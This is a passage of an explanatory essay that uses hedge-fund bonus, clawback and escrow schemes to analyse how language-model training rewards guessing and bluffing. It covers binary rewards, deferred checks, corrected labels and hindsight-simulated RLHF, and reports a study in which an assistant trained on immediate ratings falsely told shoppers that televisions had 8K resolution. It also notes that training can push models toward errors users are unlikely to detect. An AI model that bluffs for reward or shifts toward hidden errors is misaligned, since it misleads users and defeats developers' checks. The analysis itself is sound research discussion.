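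Now suppose the bank pays him a single bonus after five years. He has a 77% chance of getting that far without a collapse. By then his gains have compounded to 28%, so he receives 5.6% of the fund, compared with 5% from five annual bonuses. Given the risk of a collapse, he can expect about 4.3% of the fund under either arrangement. If the bank paid annual bonuses and recovered all of them after a collapse, he could still expect about 3.9%, whereas he would get nothing for matching the market.

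Investors could instead require the manager to put his own money in the fund. But a fair gamble doesn't change the average value of his stake, so the stake won't deter a manager who cares only about averages from gambling. The manager may also be able to offset his share of the risk with trades elsewhere.

To be sure of collecting a penalty for poor returns, investors have to hold the largest possible penalty in escrow, an account that neither side can touch until the fund closes. Foster and Young prove that any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who care only about their average payoff also keeps out skilled ones.

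Suppose the investors in a $100 million fund offer a $5 million fee for beating the benchmark by 25% over the fund's life. An imitator succeeds with probability 1/1.25, or 80%, and otherwise loses everything in escrow. A skilled manager always succeeds, but she could have earned an extra 25% on the money in escrow by investing it herself.

| Money in escrow | Skilled manager: fee minus forgone return | Unskilled manager: average fee minus average loss |
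|---|---|---|
| $16 million | 5 − 4 = $1 million | 4 − 3.2 = $0.8 million |
| $20 million | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| $24 million | 5 − 6 = −$1 million | 4 − 4.8 = −$0.8 million |

Both managers break even at $20 million. When the fee rewards a better record, a skilled manager gives up more by leaving money in escrow, and this exactly matches the imitator's greater risk of losing that money.

Foster and Young (2010) conclude in the journal version of the work, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, that postponed bonuses and clawbacks can't stop this gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy. No pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Anyone who could read Oz's books would find the 111 options long before they led to a loss.

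Waiting to find out whether good results came from skill or luck takes too long. Noe and Young consider an investor who thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or merely gambling. The manager would have to beat the market by 8% every year for about 38 years before the investor could be 95% sure of the talent.

They contrast banks with armies, which can punish a sentry for sleeping on duty even if no enemy comes. This works because an officer can see that the sentry is asleep. It is much harder to prove that a bank's risk manager made no real effort to do the job.

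### What carries over to a language model

A developer can see many more results than a hedge fund's investors can. Suppose a model either always answers a certain type of question correctly or gets it wrong 7.4% of the time, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. After 38 correct answers in a row, the developer can be 95% sure that the model always answers correctly. An investor would need 38 years to be as sure about a fund. No real model is perfect, but with thousands of questions a developer can measure the error rate directly.

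A bluffing model is also easier to catch than Oz is. He picks a gamble that succeeds nine times out of ten, but a model that invents strangers' birthdays is nearly always wrong, so anyone who checks a few dozen of its answers will notice.

Foster and Young's argument against penalties doesn't apply to a model in training either. It depends on skilled managers having a better use for the money in escrow and being free not to take part. A model has no other use for its reward and can't opt out of training, so a penalty can still separate knowledge from guessing.

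The problem remains for rare errors and for errors that graders can't recognise. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 answers, a developer needs about 30,000 test questions for a 95% chance of seeing it. More questions don't help if the grader can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, a contract clause that will fail in court in five years looks as good as a sound one every time the developer runs the test.

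For errors like these, the developer needs to check whether the documents a model consulted support its answer, which is the equivalent of reading Oz's books. It can then penalise an unsupported answer even if it happens to be right, just as the army punishes a sentry for sleeping even if no enemy comes. This penalty deters guessing without the developer having to wait for something to go wrong.

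The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, since it may leave out what led to the answer. If the developer rewards reasoning that looks careful, training will also favour reasoning that only looks careful. Comparing an answer with its source is safer because it doesn't rely on the model's account. But many useful answers, such as a new proof or a program, have no source to compare them with.

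### Late rewards and corrected labels

A developer can copy the deferred bonus by withholding the reward until after a slower check, such as an expert's review or a month of real use. This should catch more errors. But if the reward is binary, a caught error gets 0, the same as "I don't know", so guessing is still the better strategy however long the developer waits.

Waiting also makes training harder. By the time the result arrives, the model may have changed so much that it would no longer give the same response. And GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, but a user normally relies on only one, so nobody finds out how the others would have turned out.

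The developer will often have trained the model on the mistaken grade before anyone notices the error. A company can ask for a bonus back, but a developer can't take back an update in the same way, because the update has changed the model's parameters and with them its responses to other questions. The developer could restore a copy saved before the update, but would then lose everything the model had learned since. Otherwise, the developer can only counter the old update with a new one.

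Suppose a reference answer contains the wrong date of birth. In a group of eight responses, four give this date and four say "I don't know". The developer later corrects the reference answer and trains on the question again. For simplicity, suppose the responses again split four and four.

| Training round | Reward for the wrong date | Reward for "I don't know" | Advantage of the wrong date | Advantage of "I don't know" |
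|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the mistaken label | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Corrected label, binary reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected label, penalty of 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

With a binary reward, removing the reward for the wrong date has no effect in this group, and the model remains as likely to give that date as before. With a penalty of 1, the new update discourages the wrong date as strongly as the original update encouraged it. The penalty also fails if the first round made the wrong date so common that all eight responses now give it, because they all earn the same −1.

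A penalty of 1 also makes up only for the errors that someone finds. If 80% of errors come to light and the developer wants a threshold of 75%, the clawback formula gives a deduction of about 5 points in the new round for each error found. This is a rough guide, because the model changes between rounds.

If the new round consists only of discovered errors, the model may learn to abstain on everything, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's model learned to call every function buggy. Mixing in questions that the model answers well should reduce this risk.

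Late checks also favour errors that stay hidden. Suppose a false claim earns 1 point at first, and the developer deducts 5 points if the error is discovered. A false claim with a 90% chance of discovery loses 3.5 points on average (1 − 4.5), while one with a 20% chance breaks even (1 − 1). Training could therefore move a model from false claims that users can easily check towards ones that they probably never will. The executives who play down an accounting error respond to a similar incentive, although a model can drift this way without intending to conceal anything.

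### Feedback after the consequences are known

Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People usually rate a response right after the conversation, before they know whether the advice was good. A confident false answer can therefore get a better rating than an honest but disappointing one.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences first and ask for the rating afterwards. They call this hindsight simulation. Their main test uses a shopping assistant:

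1. The assistant sees a table of three products with their prices and features, such as the resolution of a television. In some cases, the table doesn't specify a feature, so the assistant can't know it.
2. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. In the usual version, the customer rates the assistant at once. In the hindsight version, the customer first finds out whether the purchase met the requirement.
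4. Training favours the assistant's responses in whichever of two conversations the customer preferred.

A larger language model played the customer during training. The researchers scored the results separately, with −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

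Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
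| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Outside shopping, the average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.43 after training with immediate ratings.

Ratings given in hindsight can discourage bluffing only if a disappointed buyer rates the assistant lower than a customer who bought nothing because of honest advice. If both gave the same rating, a false claim would still be worth making, as it is under a binary reward. The results suggest that the simulated customers did rate a bad purchase lower.

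Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the assistant can't influence it. A developer can prevent that influence by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The assistant may then convince the customer that a television has 8K resolution, but it can't change what the customer finds after taking it home. An inaccurate simulator could still teach the model other mistakes.

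The shopping test is easier than most cases of delayed error because the table contained the relevant facts from the start, so the simulation only had to show the customer what the developer already knew. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. To expose a flaw in a contract, for instance, the simulator would have to predict the dispute that brings it to light. If the simulation doesn't reveal the flaw, the customer's rating afterward will be as misleading as an immediate one.
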